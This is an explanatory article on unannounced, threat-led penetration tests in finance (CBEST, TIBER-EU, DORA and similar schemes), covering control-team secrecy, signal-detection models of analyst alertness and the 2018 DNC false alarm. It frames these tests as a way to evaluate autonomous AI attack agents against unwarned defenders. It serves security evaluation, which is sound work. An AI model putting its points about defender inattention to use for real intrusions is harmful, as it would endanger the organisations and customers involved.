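# Unannounced and threat-led penetration testing, and its use for evaluating AI attackers

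## What an unannounced test is and where the frameworks came from

In an unannounced penetration test, authorised attackers break into the live systems that run an organisation's business. The defenders are not told about the test until it is over, so they believe any attack they see is real. Financial regulators have formalised these tests, and in the European Union the most important banks, insurers and market operators must now undergo one at least every three years.

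In a typical unannounced test, a security analyst at a large bank might notice that an administrator's account has logged in to servers it has never used, and alert her colleagues, who lock the account and start looking for the intruder. Three or four people elsewhere in the bank know that the intruder works for a company the bank has hired, but they do not tell her. They record how long the analysts take to notice, whom they call and what they shut down, because the bank ordered the test largely to find that out.

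The same arrangement could also produce evidence about the attacker. An AI attacker is an AI agent that plans and carries out steps of an intrusion with little or no human direction. If one replaced the hired company, the test might show what it can do against defenders who are behaving as they normally do.

### How it differs from other security tests

Organisations buy several kinds of security test, and the names overlap. The narrowest is the vulnerability scan, in which a program checks machines for known flaws and lists those it finds. The IT department usually runs the scan on its own schedule, so its staff know when to expect it.

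In an ordinary penetration test, testers look for flaws and then try to exploit them. They usually work on one application or one part of the network, and the staff who run it usually know the test dates. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a handbook for threat-led tests, describes penetration tests as useful but limited, because they give a detailed picture of technical weaknesses, often in a single system in isolation, but don't cover a full attack on a whole organisation, including its people and procedures.

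In a red team test, the attackers have a goal to reach rather than a particular system to test. For example, they may have to reach the computer that releases large payments, and can try forging an email, exploiting a weak password or walking into a branch office. The test is partly meant to find out whether anyone notices the attack, so usually only a few people know about it.

A threat-led penetration test (TLPT) is a red team test in which the testers imitate specific threat actors that recent intelligence suggests might attack the organisation. The *Cyber Operational Resilience Intelligence-led Exercises (CORIE) Framework* (2022), from Australia's Council of Financial Regulators, gives an example. Researchers find that a state has been attacking a payment system at banks in the region to send fraudulent payments, and that it usually gets in through emails with malicious attachments. The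 testers therefore send such emails to staff who work with that payment system, move from those employees' workstations through the internal network, and simulate a fraudulent transaction.

The word "penetration" in "threat-led penetration testing" is misleading. The ECB calls the same kind of test an intelligence-led red team test, while the Bank of England calls the attackers in its own scheme penetration testing providers. The European Commission evidently saw a risk of confusion. In the recitals of the detailed EU rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), it tells firms to hire testers who can perform intelligence-led red team tests "and not only penetration tests".

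"Unannounced" and "threat-led" are also separate properties. A company can test its staff without warning and without researching who might attack it. The Australian regulators ask the more important firms to hold a yearly "Purple Exercise", in which testers use the techniques of known adversaries while openly cooperating with the defenders. Purple teaming of this kind is threat-led but fully announced. The regulators' formal tests are both threat-led and unannounced, and in most of them an outside authority also follows the test.

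### The five parties

In *What is TIBER-EU?*, its public introduction to the framework, the ECB sorts the participants into five teams. The other financial schemes have close equivalents. The control team is the few people in the tested organisation who know about the test and manage it. The blue team is everyone in the organisation and at its suppliers who defends the systems without knowing about the test. The red team testers carry out the simulated attack. The threat intelligence provider is the outside firm that researches who might attack the organisation and how. The authority, usually a central bank or financial supervisor, appoints a test manager who follows the test and validates its main steps.

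The names vary. The British and Australian schemes say "control group", and older documents say "white team".

The Commission lists the work of the security operations centre, infrastructure services, incident management and the helpdesk among the blue team's typical tasks. The test therefore also covers how helpdesk staff respond to an attacker, such as whether a clerk resets a password for a plausible stranger on the telephone.

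The organisation remains responsible for the test. Under the ECB's TIBER-EU framework, the test manager is independent of the control team and is not accountable for how the test runs or what it finds. The manager can still declare the test invalid, for instance if someone has compromised its secrecy.

Authorities differ on how far the test should double as an inspection. The Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep test managers from supervising the same firm during the test, partly so that the firm treats it as a chance to learn. In the British scheme, supervisors sit on the regulator's team alongside cyber specialists, and the regulator uses the results to assess the firm's security. The ECB is somewhere in between. It insists that nobody passes or fails a TIBER-EU test, but in its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, written for the large banks it supervises, it wants the test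 to be both a learning experience and a supervisory tool. However a guide describes the test, a firm has some reason to be less candid if it is also being inspected.

### From CBEST to a European law

The earliest of these schemes is CBEST, which the Bank of England runs with Britain's two main financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (part of the Bank) and the Financial Conduct Authority. The Bank's 2024 guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, dates the scheme from 2014, though the Bank has elsewhere given 2015. The regulator may request a test as part of its regular supervision, or after an incident to check that the repairs hold. A firm may also ask for one. The firm then hires two accredited providers, one to gather the intelligence and one to carry out the attack.

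CBEST is for firms whose failure could disturb the whole financial system. The British regulators and CREST, the body that accredits testing companies, later added STAR-FS (Simulated Targeted Attack and Response for the Finance Sector) for other firms. According to the Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide*, the procedure follows CBEST, but the firm manages the test itself and reports to the regulator. This leaves more room for cheating, which the designers seem to have expected. The hired companies must tell CREST if they suspect that a client has left its weak systems out of scope, warned the people who run them, or pressed for a more favourable report.

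Hong Kong followed in 2016. In May, Lee (2016), a senior executive director of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), presented Intelligence-led Cyber Attack Simulation Testing (iCAST) as a new testing framework. iCAST is part of a wider programme for banks that the HKMA put into effect that December, according to its *Cybersecurity Fortification Initiative (CFI)*.

The ECB and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming) in May 2018. They worried that each country would invent its own scheme, and that a bank operating in several countries would then face incompatible tests of the same computers. TIBER-EU therefore relies on mutual recognition. When a test meets the requirements, the test manager leading it signs an attestation, which authorities in other countries can rely on instead of ordering their own tests. The ECB lists twenty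 countries that have adopted the framework, including Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are outside the EU.

No EU-wide law required firms to take part until the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which the EU adopted in December 2022 and which has applied since 17 January 2025. Article 26 requires selected financial firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, though the competent authority can ask for more or less frequent tests. According to the text in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions and take place on live production systems. A function is critical or important if its failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal standing.

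The lawmakers required the detailed rules to follow the existing TIBER-EU framework, and in January 2025 the ECB revised TIBER-EU to fit the Act. NVISO, a security company that sells such tests, compared the old and new versions in *What's new for TIBER-EU?* and found that much of the change was in vocabulary and firmer procedure. For example, the 2018 text left the number and type of attack scenarios open, while the new one specifies a shortlist of at least three. The new version also made purple teaming after the attack compulsory.

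The detailed rules themselves, the Commission's delegated regulation, appeared on 18 June 2025 and came into force on 8 July. They settle who must be tested. The Commission names:

- banks that regulators have classed as systemically important, globally or nationally, and members of their groups
- payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the two previous years, and electronic money institutions of similar size
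- central securities depositories and central counterparties, which hold securities and stand between the two sides of a trade
- the leading trading venues and the largest insurers

An authority can excuse a firm on this list if its risk or importance does not justify a test. It can also add other kinds of firm, and the Commission says it may need to consider crypto-asset service providers. In November 2025 the ECB added the last of these documents, a guide for the banks it classes as "significant institutions", for which it is the authority. Each bank the ECB selects must name a single contact person for the test, so that as few people as possible know it is coming.

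### A voluntary framework and a legal duty

TIBER-EU and the Act now describe nearly the same test, but only the Act is law. TIBER-EU is a handbook that each authority can choose to adopt. An authority that adopts it decides which firms to invite or oblige to take the test, and firms can also volunteer. According to the ECB, the Act and the delegated regulation set out what a test must achieve, and TIBER-EU explains how to carry it out. The law prevails if TIBER-EU differs from it.

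The EU's technical standards and TIBER-EU differ in places. NVISO noticed that under the standards, the attack scenarios have to target every critical or important function in the scope of the test, while under TIBER-EU the shortlist may leave some out. A firm that followed only TIBER-EU on this point could fail to meet its legal duty.

The consequences of a badly run test also depend on whether it is voluntary or compulsory. In a voluntary test, the firm risks losing the attestation, and with it recognition abroad, but it may continue the test for its own benefit. In a compulsory test of a large bank, the ECB can stop the exercise and order a new one. If a bank volunteers for a TIBER test, the ECB will not count it as the compulsory test or move the compulsory test's due date.

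CBEST fits neither description neatly. The Bank of England calls it a guiding framework and writes of regulators who "request" a test, but the request comes from the firm's own supervisor, so it carries much more weight than an invitation. In Hong Kong, the expectation has a statutory basis. The HKMA's *Supervisory Approach on Cyber Risk Management* (2024), a guideline issued under the Banking Ordinance, assigns iCAST to banks whose inherent risk is "medium" or "high". When the HKMA revised the scheme, its *Cybersecurity Fortification Initiative 2.0* (2020) gave the group containing the major retail banks until the end of June 2022 to complete the test, and the last group until the end of 2023.

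Institutions in Australia take part by invitation. The country's Council of Financial Regulators released the CORIE framework in December 2020, tried it on a few important institutions in 2021 and began a wider rollout in July 2022. The size of the test depends on the institution's risk tier. An institution in the top tier faces three scenarios against two critical services over five to nine months, while one in the third tier faces a single ready-made scenario over four or five months.

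### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who orders the test | Who may attack | Who knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST (UK) | The regulator, or the firm with the regulator's agreement | An accredited outside company | Control team, hired companies, regulator |
| STAR-FS (UK) | Usually the firm itself | An accredited outside company | Control team and hired companies; the regulator too, if the test is to count as a supervisory one |
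| TIBER-EU | An authority, or a firm that volunteers; compulsory for firms selected under the Act | Outside testers as a rule, the firm's own staff by exception | Control team, the firm's management body, hired companies, authority |
| iCAST (Hong Kong) | The HKMA, for banks at medium or high risk | Testers with listed qualifications | Not the blue team, according to UD |
| CORIE (Australia) | The regulators, by invitation | An outside company that meets minimum standards | Control team, hired companies, regulators' coordinators |
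| CISA red team (US) | CISA for federal agencies; other organisations can ask for a test | CISA's own red team | A few "trusted agents" in the organisation |

The entry on secrecy in Hong Kong is the weakest in the table because it relies on a security vendor's account. The HKMA's 2020 revision added requirements for the blue team to measure how well banks detect, respond to and recover from an attack, but the HKMA does not specify in its summary of the changes who may know about a test beforehand.

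The American tests differ most from the European pattern. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, uses its own staff to carry out attacks, so the authority is also the red team. The law allows it to look for weaknesses in federal information systems without notifying the agency concerned or getting its permission. In 2023 it used this power on a large civilian agency in an exercise that lasted about eight months. The red team first imitated a foreign state's hackers without warning the defenders, then spent three months working openly with the defenders. CISA also tests organisations outside the federal government with their consent. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one such test, requested by an operator of critical infrastructure.

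## Why the defenders are not told

Real intruders give no notice, but a security team that expects a test can prepare for it. Managers can put more analysts on the night shift and postpone holidays. Analysts can read logs they usually ignore and report alerts they would otherwise close. An announced test therefore tends to overstate how well the team detects attacks in an ordinary week.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) says that telling the blue team about a test compromises it, because the organisation then learns nothing about how it would handle an unexpected attack. The guidance also treats escalation, in which analysts report an attack they believe is real to their superiors, as a key part of the test.

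Before these schemes existed, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) advised US federal agencies in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* that covert testing gives a better indication of everyday security, because system administrators "will not have heightened awareness". Neither their guide nor the ECB's guidance gives data for this, so the claim has to rest on more general research on attention and decisions.

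A warning could also slow the response. Analysts who know that a test is under way can attribute any strange login to the test, and may wait for someone to confirm that an attack is real before they disconnect a server. An announced test could therefore make a team look better at detecting attacks than it is, but slower at containing them.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people make decisions on unclear evidence, makes the argument about detection more precise. It separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, describe the model for researchers studying mood and anxiety disorders, but it applies equally well to security alerts.

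Suppose an analyst scores each alert by how suspicious it looks. Attacks score higher on average than harmless alerts, but an administrator who logs in at 3 a.m. to repair a server can trigger an alert with a high score, and a careful intruder can keep scores low by acting like an administrator. The model assumes that the two sets of scores follow overlapping bell curves of the same width.

The analyst's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations, the usual measure of a bell curve's width:

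d′ = (average score of attacks − average score of harmless alerts) ÷ standard deviation

If d′ is 0, she cannot tell attacks from harmless alerts at all. Better tools and training should raise it.

She also needs a decision threshold, the score above which she reports an alert as an attack. She can move the threshold without changing d′. If she lowers it, she catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

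The best threshold depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an alert has a pattern ten times as common among attacks as among harmless alerts. If half of all alerts are attacks, this one probably is an attack. But if only 1 alert in 1,000 is an attack, about 100 harmless alerts will show the pattern for every attack that does.

An "ideal observer" makes the best possible use of the evidence, and reports an alert only when the evidence outweighs those odds. If scores count standard deviations above the average harmless alert, the ideal threshold is:

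threshold = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where β = (harmless alerts ÷ attacks) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed attack)

The first term, d′/2, is the midpoint between the two averages. The second term, the natural logarithm of β divided by d′, raises the threshold when attacks are rare and lowers it when missing an attack is worse than a false alarm. Dividing by d′ makes expectations matter less to an analyst with high sensitivity, who can put more trust in what she sees.

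### What a warning does to the ideal analyst

As an illustration, an analyst might have a d′ of 3 and consider a false alarm as bad as a missed attack. With her threshold at the midpoint, she would correctly judge 93% of attacks and 93% of harmless alerts.

If 1 alert in 1,000 is an attack, β is 999 and the ideal threshold is 1.5 + ln(999)/3, or about 3.8. The average attack scores 3, which is below the threshold, so she catches only about 21% of attacks. If a warning raises the rate to 1 in 10, β falls to 9 and the threshold to about 2.2. She now catches about 78% of attacks, although her skill and tools are the same.

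| Attacks among alerts | Ideal threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts reported as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.8 | 21% | 0.007% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 3.6 | 28% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 78% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.5 | 93% | 6.7% |

Even a rumour of a test could affect the result. If it merely doubled the attack rate the analyst expected, from 1 to 2 in 1,000, she would catch 28% of attacks instead of 21%.

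A team might work for a fortnight as if it had been warned, but it can't do so all year because it would raise too many false alarms. Out of 100,000 alerts, 100 of which are attacks, the unwarned analyst catches 21 attacks and raises about 7 false alarms. Suppose a warning makes her expect 1 attack in 10 alerts, while the true rate stays at 1 in 1,000. She then catches 78 attacks but raises nearly 1,300 false alarms.

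In practice, a missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm, which narrows the gap. If it does 100 times as much harm, the ideal analyst catches 77% of attacks without a warning and 99% with one. But the warned analyst also reports 24% of harmless alerts.

Most intrusions also give defenders more than one chance to catch the attacker. Suppose an attacker sets off five alerts and the analyst judges each one independently, with equal costs as before. The attacker gets past all five about 31% of the time if the analyst has not been warned, and about 0.05% of the time if the analyst has. Real alerts are not independent, since an intruder who passes for an administrator once will probably do so again. Even so, an evaluator who tested an AI attacker only against warned defenders could seriously underestimate it.

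Locke and Robinson point out that people commonly move their threshold in the right direction, but less far than an ideal observer would. They reanalysed an experiment in which volunteers told a high tone from a low one, and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high tone as for the low one. The ideal threshold was 0.4 standard deviations from the midpoint, but volunteers without mood or anxiety symptoms moved theirs by only 0.13 on average. If analysts also adjust too little, a warning would change their detection rate by less than the table suggests.

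The example holds d′ fixed, but a warned team would probably raise d′ by collecting more data or asking a second analyst to look, which would widen the gap.

### Experiments with rare targets

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mainly through visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues found that people become much more likely to miss a target as it becomes rarer, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In later experiments, making targets rarer without changing anything else raised the share that people missed from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

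*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which targets appeared in about half the trials with one in which they appeared in 1–30%. When targets were rare, people's thresholds, meaning how much evidence they needed before reporting a target, were higher by about 1.8 standard deviations of the differences between people, which is a very large effect for psychology. Their sensitivity, or ability to distinguish targets, hardly changed. The worked example assumes this pattern.

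The true effect may be smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked usable data. Few experiments used targets rarer than 1%, and real attacks may well be rarer than that.

Experience doesn't seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that drivers, too, notice road hazards less often when hazards are rare, and reviews earlier attempts to reduce the effect, many of which had little success.

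Feedback complicates the comparison with security work. The threshold shifted further when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because they kept seeing that targets were rare. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reversed, and people began to count more borderline cases as targets. Security analysts are probably somewhere in between, because they soon learn that most of the alerts they investigate are harmless but may not hear about an attack they missed for months, if ever.

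Some of the lowest detection rates come from a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The 27% is close to the 21% in the worked example only by coincidence, because the example's d′ was arbitrary.

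### Cancers hidden in routine work

The nearest equivalent to a comparison of unannounced and announced tests comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital over nine months, using invented names. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The extra cases raised the share of mammograms showing cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

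Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew they were in an experiment, and half the cases showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the radiologists in the clinic had missed 30% of the same ones. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. False alarms were more common in the laboratory, at 27% against 20%, but that difference could be due to chance.

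By the standard formulas, these error rates imply a lower threshold in the laboratory than in the clinic and a higher d′, about 1.8 compared with 1.4. The estimate is rough because it pools different radiologists, but it suggests that the radiologists may also have distinguished the images better when they knew about the study.

Evans and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of rarity, but their two settings also differed in other ways, which was a weakness for that purpose. For instance, the radiologists in the laboratory knew that no patient depended on their answers. These differences matter less when deciding whether to warn defenders, because a warning also changes several things at once. It tells defenders that someone is watching them and that there is something to find.

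### From radiologists to security teams

Rarity has a similar effect on people handling email. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had volunteers do simulated clerical work with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of each group's messages, so a volunteer in the 1% group faced about three. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer.

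Sawyer and Hancock concluded that automatic filters, by removing most malicious emails before anyone sees them, make the remaining ones rarer and so easier to miss. The same could happen in a security operations centre, where software discards most events before an analyst looks at the rest.

None of these experiments compared a warned security team with an unwarned one facing the same attack, and such comparisons are scarce. The claim that a warning inflates detection rates is therefore an inference, though a fairly strong one, since the effect appears in several kinds of work and among professionals. The size of the effect in a bank is much less certain, because security analysts can follow a suspicion for days, ask colleagues and search for more evidence, while a radiologist judges one set of images and moves on.

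### Mystery patients

Hospitals use unannounced tests for much the same reason as banks. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes 95 drills in 49 New York City emergency departments between December 2015 and May 2016. In each drill, an actor walked in and described symptoms and travel that suggested either measles or Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a dangerous viral infection. Actors simulating measles also had a painted rash. Up to two employees at each hospital, called "trusted agents", helped to arrange the visit. No other staff knew about it, so the agents played much the same role as a bank's control team.

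A hospital passed if its staff gave the patient a mask and isolated them from other people. Staff did so in 78% of the drills, but 19 of the 49 hospitals failed at least once. Many of the failures likely happened because staff didn't ask about recent travel. They masked and isolated the patient 88% of the time when they asked, but only 21% of the time when they didn't. Only 36% of staff cleaned their hands, which people might well be more careful to do if they knew an evaluator was in the room.

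Health officials repeated the exercise more widely in 2026, with an actor who pretended to have caught avian influenza from a sick duck in Central Park. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff masked and isolated the patient in 44 of 73 drills, or 60%. The staff who first screened the patient asked about contact with sick or dead animals in only seven drills. Clinicians wore all the recommended protective equipment in a quarter of the drills in which they saw the patient.

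Some of these drills took place in winter, when ordinary flu was circulating, and Kyaw and colleagues suggest that this made clinicians less likely to suspect a new disease. Signal detection theory would predict the same, because clinicians need more evidence to justify suspecting a rare illness when a common one produces the same symptoms.

The drills are limited evidence for secrecy because none were announced, so the results cannot show how much a warning would have helped. Secrecy may also have failed in places. In 2026 each facility's coordinator received a one-page handout on avian influenza before the drill, and Kyaw and colleagues acknowledge that some staff might have learned of the drill in advance or while it was going on.

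### The case for announced exercises

Many practitioners think defenders learn more when they know about the exercise. In an unannounced test, a team that misses an attack learns nothing from it until someone reveals the test, perhaps months later. In purple teaming, the attacker can carry out one technique, ask whether any alert appeared, and repeat it until the defenders have fixed the gap. A team could get through several techniques in an afternoon. Rapid7, a security vendor, describes the aim as refining detection and response in real time, with no attempt to surprise the defenders.

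Piazza, who has spent more than five years as an in-house red team engineer, says that wherever he works, the company builds a red team, the red team does great work, and the blue team falls behind. He suggests that a cooperative exercise may be a better starting point for some organisations.

Scarfone and colleagues consider covert tests more realistic, but they also see advantages in announced ones. Announced tests are cheaper and less risky, and staff can learn by watching the testers. They are also more thorough, because covert testers have to work slowly to avoid notice and usually get in through the most basic flaws, leaving many others undiscovered.

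These are good reasons to hold announced exercises, and they may be reason enough for a team with very weak defences not to run a secret test. If the team's tools record nothing that distinguishes an intruder from an employee, its d′ is close to 0 and being more alert will not help. A long secret test would mostly confirm what the team could have learned in a day.

An announced exercise can show whether a team is able to detect a technique it is looking for, but not whether an analyst with hundreds of other alerts would notice it on an ordinary night, or whether her manager would believe her. An organisation that wants to know both has to run the unannounced test first, because defenders who have already seen the attackers' methods will be looking for them.

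## How the control team keeps the test secret

Some people in the organisation must know about an unannounced test so that they can hire the attackers, agree what they may access, and recognise their work when a manager reports a break-in. These people form the control team. Regulators want the team to be as small as possible, because anyone who knows about the test might warn the defenders.

### Who sits on the team

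The control team lead runs the test from day to day. In TIBER-EU, the bank's board delegates responsibility for the test to the lead, who needs direct access to senior management and the authority to take full control of the test. The ECB recommends someone who has dealt with crises and red team tests and who knows both the bank's computers and its business. Few people have all this experience, so other members of the team can fill the gaps. A deputy should be available at all times.

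A bank may also hire a control team lead from outside. It should vet this person, who can't also be working for the companies that supply the threat intelligence or carry out the attack.

The lead then chooses a few experts on the systems the testers will attack. The ECB advises picking those with the broadest knowledge, so the team needs fewer of them. In CBEST, the Bank of England usually expects only one expert for each system.

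The team also includes a senior executive, typically the chief operating officer, the chief information officer or the head of information security. This executive rarely spends much time on the test, but the lead can take urgent decisions to them in confidence. If an outside company runs some of the bank's critical systems, a few of that company's employees may join too. Lawyers and purchasing staff who help for a day or two learn only the outline of the test and that they must keep it secret.

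Members also need to be in roles where they will hear about incidents. The Bank of England wants the control group to consist of senior people at the top of the escalation chain, where the most serious incidents end up, and gives similar advice for STAR-FS. The ECB wants at least one member to be able to learn of anything the defenders or their suppliers detect. If the head of security is on the team, for example, a serious alarm should eventually reach someone who can tell whether it is part of the test.

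### The authority's say over membership

In both TIBER-EU and CBEST, the firm chooses its own control team but needs the authority's agreement. In TIBER-EU, the test manager validates the initial members and every later change. In CBEST, the team's co-ordinator must ask the regulator before adding or removing anyone, and the firm can't complete the early "engagement" stage until the regulator has agreed to the main members.

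This helps the authority keep firms from putting too many people on the control team. Defenders who join can no longer be tested, so a firm worried about the result could put much of its security department on the team.

The schemes divide responsibility a little differently. In CBEST, an executive sponsor is accountable for the whole assessment and the co-ordinator manages it. In TIBER-EU, the lead makes day-to-day decisions and the senior executive mainly handles difficult ones. CREST, the British accreditation body, uses an arrangement close to CBEST's in its new international guidance. Healy (2026) writes in *CREST publishes guidance on Threat-Led Penetration Testing for Financial Services* that a "Senior Accountable Executive" must sign off the test, while a control group manages it on a strict need-to-know basis.

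### How much work it takes

The ECB estimates how many hours a week the lead and the other members will spend on each phase of a test. Multiplying these weekly hours by the length of each phase gives the totals below.

| Phase | Length | Hours for the lead | Hours for each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 24 weeks | 96–192 | 48–96 |
| Threat intelligence | 4–6 weeks | 32–96 | 16–48 |
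| Planning and carrying out the attack | 14–15 weeks | 140–450 | 112–240 |
| Closure | 18 weeks | 144–216 | 72–144 |
| **Whole test** | **60–63 weeks** | **412–954** | **248–528** |

A control team made up of a lead and four colleagues would need about 1,400 to 3,100 hours of staff time, or roughly one to two years of full-time work for one person. This doesn't include time spent by the hired companies or the defenders.

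The team has to hide its work for 42 to 45 weeks, until the attack is over. By then the lead may have spent 268 to 738 hours on it. During the attack, the work can take up to 30 hours a week, which leaves little time for the lead's usual job and may be hard to explain to colleagues.

### Tools of secrecy

The simplest way to keep a test secret is to restrict who may know about it. The European Commission limits information about a planned or running test to the control team, the firm's management body, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the authority. That can still be many people, since a large bank's board may have a dozen or more members and could outnumber the control team.

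Control team members can sign non-disclosure agreements. The ECB describes these partly as protection for the members themselves, presumably because a signed agreement shows that the bank required them to keep the test secret from their colleagues.

Everyone involved refers to the firm by a code name, which the Bank of England says should be unrelated to the firm's real name. The code name makes a stray email less likely to reveal that a test is going on. It also makes it harder for someone who reads a leaked report to tell whose weaknesses it describes.

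At the start, the team agrees on secure channels for messages and documents. Ordinary email would be a poor choice because the bank's administrators may be able to read it, and the testers may too once they have broken in.

The ECB also requires the bank to arrange its contracts discreetly. If a purchase order naming a well-known red team company went through the bank's usual approval system, staff could learn of the test months before it starts.

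Gathering intelligence for the test can also reveal it. The researchers need to find out what an attacker could learn about the bank, but if they probe its systems directly, the defenders may notice. The Bank of England therefore tells researchers to avoid direct contact with the target bank as far as possible. The bank's own threat intelligence staff could save the researchers a lot of work, but might guess from their questions that there is a test. The ECB allows the researchers to talk to these staff if the control team lead first takes steps to keep the test secret.

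CBEST assesses how good the firm's own threat intelligence staff are. This assessment is formally part of the intelligence phase, but in practice the assessors interview the staff after the attack, because earlier questions would suggest that a test was under way. Within the firm, only the control group may see the final intelligence reports until the whole process is over.

### What happens when someone raises the alarm

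Suppose the testers have taken over an administrator's account at a bank. At 2 a.m. an analyst notices the account copying files from a payments server. She locks it and calls the incident manager, who wakes the head of security.

When an analyst detects an intruder, the control team should hear about it, because the Commission requires firms to make sure the team is told of any detection by their own or their suppliers' staff. The team's lead must first check whether the intruder is one of the testers. The testers log everything they do, so the lead can compare their log with the analyst's report. If the two don't match, the intruder may be real, and the team shouldn't stop staff from responding.

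If they do match, the team mostly leaves the defenders alone. The ECB wants the team to stop an escalation only if the response would do unwanted harm to the business or involve outsiders who can't reasonably take part. The analyst can lock more accounts, and the incident manager can call colleagues in from home. The head of security, who is on the control team in this example, already knows the answers but has to ask the same questions he would ask about a real attack.

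By morning the incident manager wants to shut down the payments servers to cut the intruder off. This might be sensible against a real thief, but here it would stop customers' payments for the sake of an exercise. The ECB gives three examples of an escalation that has got out of control: shutting down critical servers, reporting to the firm's supervisor and reporting to the police. The lead should then pause the test and deal with the escalation, revealing as little as possible so that the test can continue afterwards.

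The control team has to plan for reports to outside bodies, since a real attack might oblige the bank to make them. The ECB tells the team to prepare procedures for holding back messages to the police, computer emergency response teams and the platforms on which firms share warnings. A false warning on one of these platforms could send other banks looking for an attacker who doesn't exist.

In the example, the head of security could refuse the shutdown without revealing the test by saying that he accepts the risk. If the incident manager keeps pressing, the team may have to tell her the truth. The Commission allows this only for "cogent reasons" and with the test manager's prior agreement, but one of the reasons it gives is to protect the secret after a defender has detected the test. If the incident manager isn't told, she might keep asking questions and alert many more people at the bank.

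Each intervention also reduces the evidence the test produces. Once the lead has blocked the shutdown, the team can still record that the incident manager decided on it, and when, but it can't learn how long the bank would have needed to restore its payments.

### The false alarm at the Democratic National Committee

Sometimes the first person to notice a test works for neither the organisation nor its suppliers. This happened to the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the US Democratic Party's national body, in August 2018. Russian hackers had broken into its computers two years earlier, and the midterm elections were less than three months away.

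*Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018) draws on an interview with Bob Lord, the DNC's chief security officer. In the early hours of Tuesday 21 August, two companies warned Lord about a website that imitated the login page of VoteBuilder, the party's voter database. They were Lookout, which searches the internet for threats, and DigitalOcean, which hosted the suspected hacker's account.

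Lord and the contractor that ran VoteBuilder concluded that someone was almost ready to steal party officials' passwords. The site was live, but no one had started trying to lure people to it. DigitalOcean suspended the account, and the DNC contacted federal law enforcement.

On a Wednesday in 2018, the DNC announced an attempted hack of its voter database. Late that night it said the apparent attack was an unauthorised test by a third party (Good, 2018, *DNC now says earlier attempt to hack voter database an unauthorized phishing*). The test used a fake page and was part of an exercise for the party's Michigan branch. Gizmodo's *DNC now says hacking attempt was just a phishing test* identifies the page's makers as DigiDems, a group that works with Democratic campaigns. DigiDems said its tests of the Michigan campaign's internal security had "tripped an external alarm".

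Reports differ on who the testers were. Barrow describes a technology company that the Michigan Democrats had hired, while MPR News' *DNC says attempted cyberattack wasn't Russia. It was a test from Michigan* (2018) describes friendly volunteers. In either case, the people who received the alarm, including Lord and the contractor that ran the database, didn't know about the test. A Michigan member of the DNC told Barrow that he and other prominent Democrats in the state hadn't known either. The DNC took almost two days to establish that the attack was a test.

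The response disrupted some campaigning in the meantime. According to VICE's *Democrats scared the shit out of themselves*, the DNC locked every voter-file account unused for more than 90 days and did not tell the state parties, so some volunteers could not log in to knock on doors or phone voters. A DNC official apologised to the state parties, and the DNC said it would write new rules for states that wanted to run such exercises.

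A control team chosen under the European or British rules would probably have prevented most of this. It would have included someone near the top of the DNC's escalation chain, and perhaps someone from the contractor, and either could have identified the page on Tuesday morning. Lord similarly told Barrow that anyone who runs a phishing test has to notify the other relevant parties. A control team could not have stopped Lookout from finding the page, but it could have made sure that Lookout's warning reached someone who knew what the page was.

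Nobody stepped in during the DNC's false alarm, so the response escalated to law enforcement and a national lockout. The party learned that outside companies would warn it about a suspicious site, which several officials found reassuring, and that its emergency measures could shut out its own volunteers. A well-run test might have missed this, because a control team would likely have stopped the escalation before the lockout.

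### What happens if the secret gets out

The test stops being secret when the defenders learn that the attack is a test, for instance because a member of the control team warns them. It remains secret if a defender catches the testers but still believes the attack is real.

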